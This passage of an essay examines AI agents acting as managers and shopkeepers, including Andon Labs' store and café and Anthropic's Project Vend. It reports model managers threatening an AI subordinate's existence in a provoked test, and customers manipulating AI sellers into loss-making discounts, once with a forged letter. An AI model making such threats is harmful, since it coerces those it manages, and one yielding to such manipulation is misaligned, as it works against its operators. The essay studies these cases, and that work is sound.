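According to a PYMNTS article, one reason the estimate is fairly small is that apartment buildings are usually almost full, so they have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive building nearby. A landlord who can't take in a rival's tenants gains little from the rival's higher rent, so coordinating is less profitable.

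These studies measure rents, so they can't show whether property managers became greedier or more indifferent to tenants. The recession results suggest that a manager who followed the software's recommendations would sometimes have charged tenants less than one who ignored them. The studies also compare the software's users only with landlords who set rents independently, and a human consultant who pooled the same confidential data might have raised rents just as much.

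### A worker late for 17 of 23 shifts

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco selling books, candles, games and other goods, has an AI boss in a much fuller sense. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna the job of setting up a shop and running it at a profit, with a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and an internet connection. Luna ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, whom it could observe through security cameras, according to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026).

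In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker. The company wrote that, as far as it knew, no AI boss had fired a human before (quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). Whether that is true depends on what counts as firing, since ride-hailing apps can already close a driver's account.

According to Andon Labs, the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Eventually, people at the lab told Luna to look up its policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable.

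Even then, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

A colleague of the dismissed worker had few complaints about working for AI. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), he calls it the easiest job he has ever had and Luna "a damn near non-entity". He had found the dismissed worker unreliable and strange to work with, and was more worried that the shop wasn't making money.

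### What Luna's leniency shows

Luna is a clear counterexample to the idea that an AI boss must be harsher than a human one. The argument from coercion assumes that an AI boss will punish every breach. Luna had a goal of making a profit, a written rule and a worker who was usually late, yet it did not act until it was reminded to punish the seventeenth breach.

If Luna had a bad influence on the worker, it was by not punishing lateness. Someone who arrives late a few times without consequences has less reason to hurry. But the worker may have been just as late in earlier jobs, and the colleague with the same boss does not seem to have had the same problem. The lateness also cost the operator money, so it is the opposite of drift.

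The case is a weak test of coercion, because Luna had little power to coerce anyone. Andon Labs formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the lab's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Luna told Sherwood News that it passed major decisions, including policy changes, to the lab for approval. Workers whose pay depended on Luna might have been more careful about timekeeping and less relaxed when describing it to a journalist.

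The account also comes mostly from the company that designed the experiment, employed the worker and decided when to intervene. Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager, so Petersson's remark about what a human would have done is an informed guess. Luna's patience might reflect the model's character, its poor memory or the lab's instructions, and what to expect from other AI bosses depends on which it was. A better memory alone might have made Luna much stricter.

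Other evidence suggests that models can apply a lot of pressure. In a 2026 test, four models acting as managers dealt with an AI subordinate that refused a task, and they threatened its existence in 166 of 240 conversations. Two Anthropic models rarely went that far. The scenario was built to provoke threats and the subordinate was a program, so the test doesn't show how the same models would treat people, who can be hurt, resign or go to court.

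### The barista in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows how much an AI boss can change when its operator replaces the model. The café's manager, an AI agent called Mona, advertised for a barista on LinkedIn. It passed over applicants with doctorates and hired Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years.

Grzelczak found Mona flexible at first, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Later, it began checking supplies down to the box and asking why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. As far as he could tell, Mona changed because Andon Labs had switched it from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

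This comparison has an advantage over the shop because the worker, the café and the manager's name all stayed the same. But Mona's balance had also fallen from 300,000 kronor to 18,486 in under three months, and any manager might become more demanding as the money ran out. Andon Labs could investigate by switching between the models several times without telling the staff which one was in charge, and asking them each week to rate how controlling Mona was.

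The questions about buns are a small example of how an AI boss might cause drift. A barista who is asked about buns every day may start pressing customers to buy more. There is no report that Grzelczak did, and when the journalist asked for a cinnamon bun, he had none to sell because Mona hadn't ordered any. If he did start, and still pressed customers a year later in a café where nobody cared whether he did, that might be a preference shift, or at least a habit.

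Mona's instructions might also explain some of its early flexibility. Daily Sabah reports that Andon Labs had told it to run the café profitably, but also to be friendly and easygoing. An operator that wanted a stricter boss could have written different instructions. Findings about how gently an AI treats its staff may therefore reflect the operator's instructions as much as the technology.

Mona's mistakes still made work harder. It often messaged staff outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery although the driver had no way to get in. A worker who depended on the job could find it hard to refuse to come in at that hour, even though the problem came from incompetence rather than a plan to exploit anyone. The café did pass an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities,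 Fortune reports.

The staff showed little sign of fearing Mona. They told it that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and it agreed to stop. After it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, among other odd purchases, they displayed the items to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' post quoted by Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Few employees would mock a human manager so openly, and doing so might be cruel. Here it harmed nobody, unless it embarrassed the lab, which published the story itself.

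### Customers who tricked an AI shopkeeper

Customers had already found AI shopkeepers easy to take advantage of. In Project Vend, which Anthropic began with Andon Labs in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, and customers talked it into discounts and sales at a loss. The two companies later put an AI-run vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where people quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Fortune's staff also tried to trick one of Andon Labs' AI sellers, and one staff member used a fake letter.

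A shop run by a language model resembles the experiments in which people exploited an AI that cooperated with them, except that the goods are real and the conversation is open-ended. Customers could invent a story, appeal to fairness or keep asking until the seller gave in. An AI that tries to please each customer gives them many opportunities to exploit it.

However, these customers knew they were part of a test. Anthropic and Andon Labs wanted to learn how the shopkeeper would fail, so an employee who talked it into a bad deal was arguably helping them. Journalists had a further reason to try, since a machine that gives away its stock makes a better story. Someone who would forge a letter to fool an experimental vending machine may never consider cheating a corner shop that way.

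Whether the tricks were wrong depends partly on the owners' attitude. If a company invites people to test its software and accepts the losses, they don't take anything from it against its will. The same trick played on a small shop that relies on an AI to answer customers would be fraud. Project Vend therefore shows that people can exploit an AI counterparty when they feel free to, but it gives little idea of how many would do it to a business that couldn't afford the loss.

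It also lacks a human comparison. Employees might have talked a friendly colleague into the same discounts, particularly if the company was paying. Anthropic could test this by having a person run the shop through the same chat system in some weeks, and truthfully telling customers each week whether a human or an AI was in charge. Both shopkeepers would need the same rules on discounts. Otherwise, customers might ask the AI for more just because it agreed more often.

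Andon Labs may already have some of the data for such a study. It wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it had few enough vending machines to check almost every customer interaction by hand for misbehaviour by the AI, such as scamming customers. Researchers could search the same conversations for false claims by customers, then test whether people who had successfully lied to the machine went on to lie more often to a human shopkeeper.
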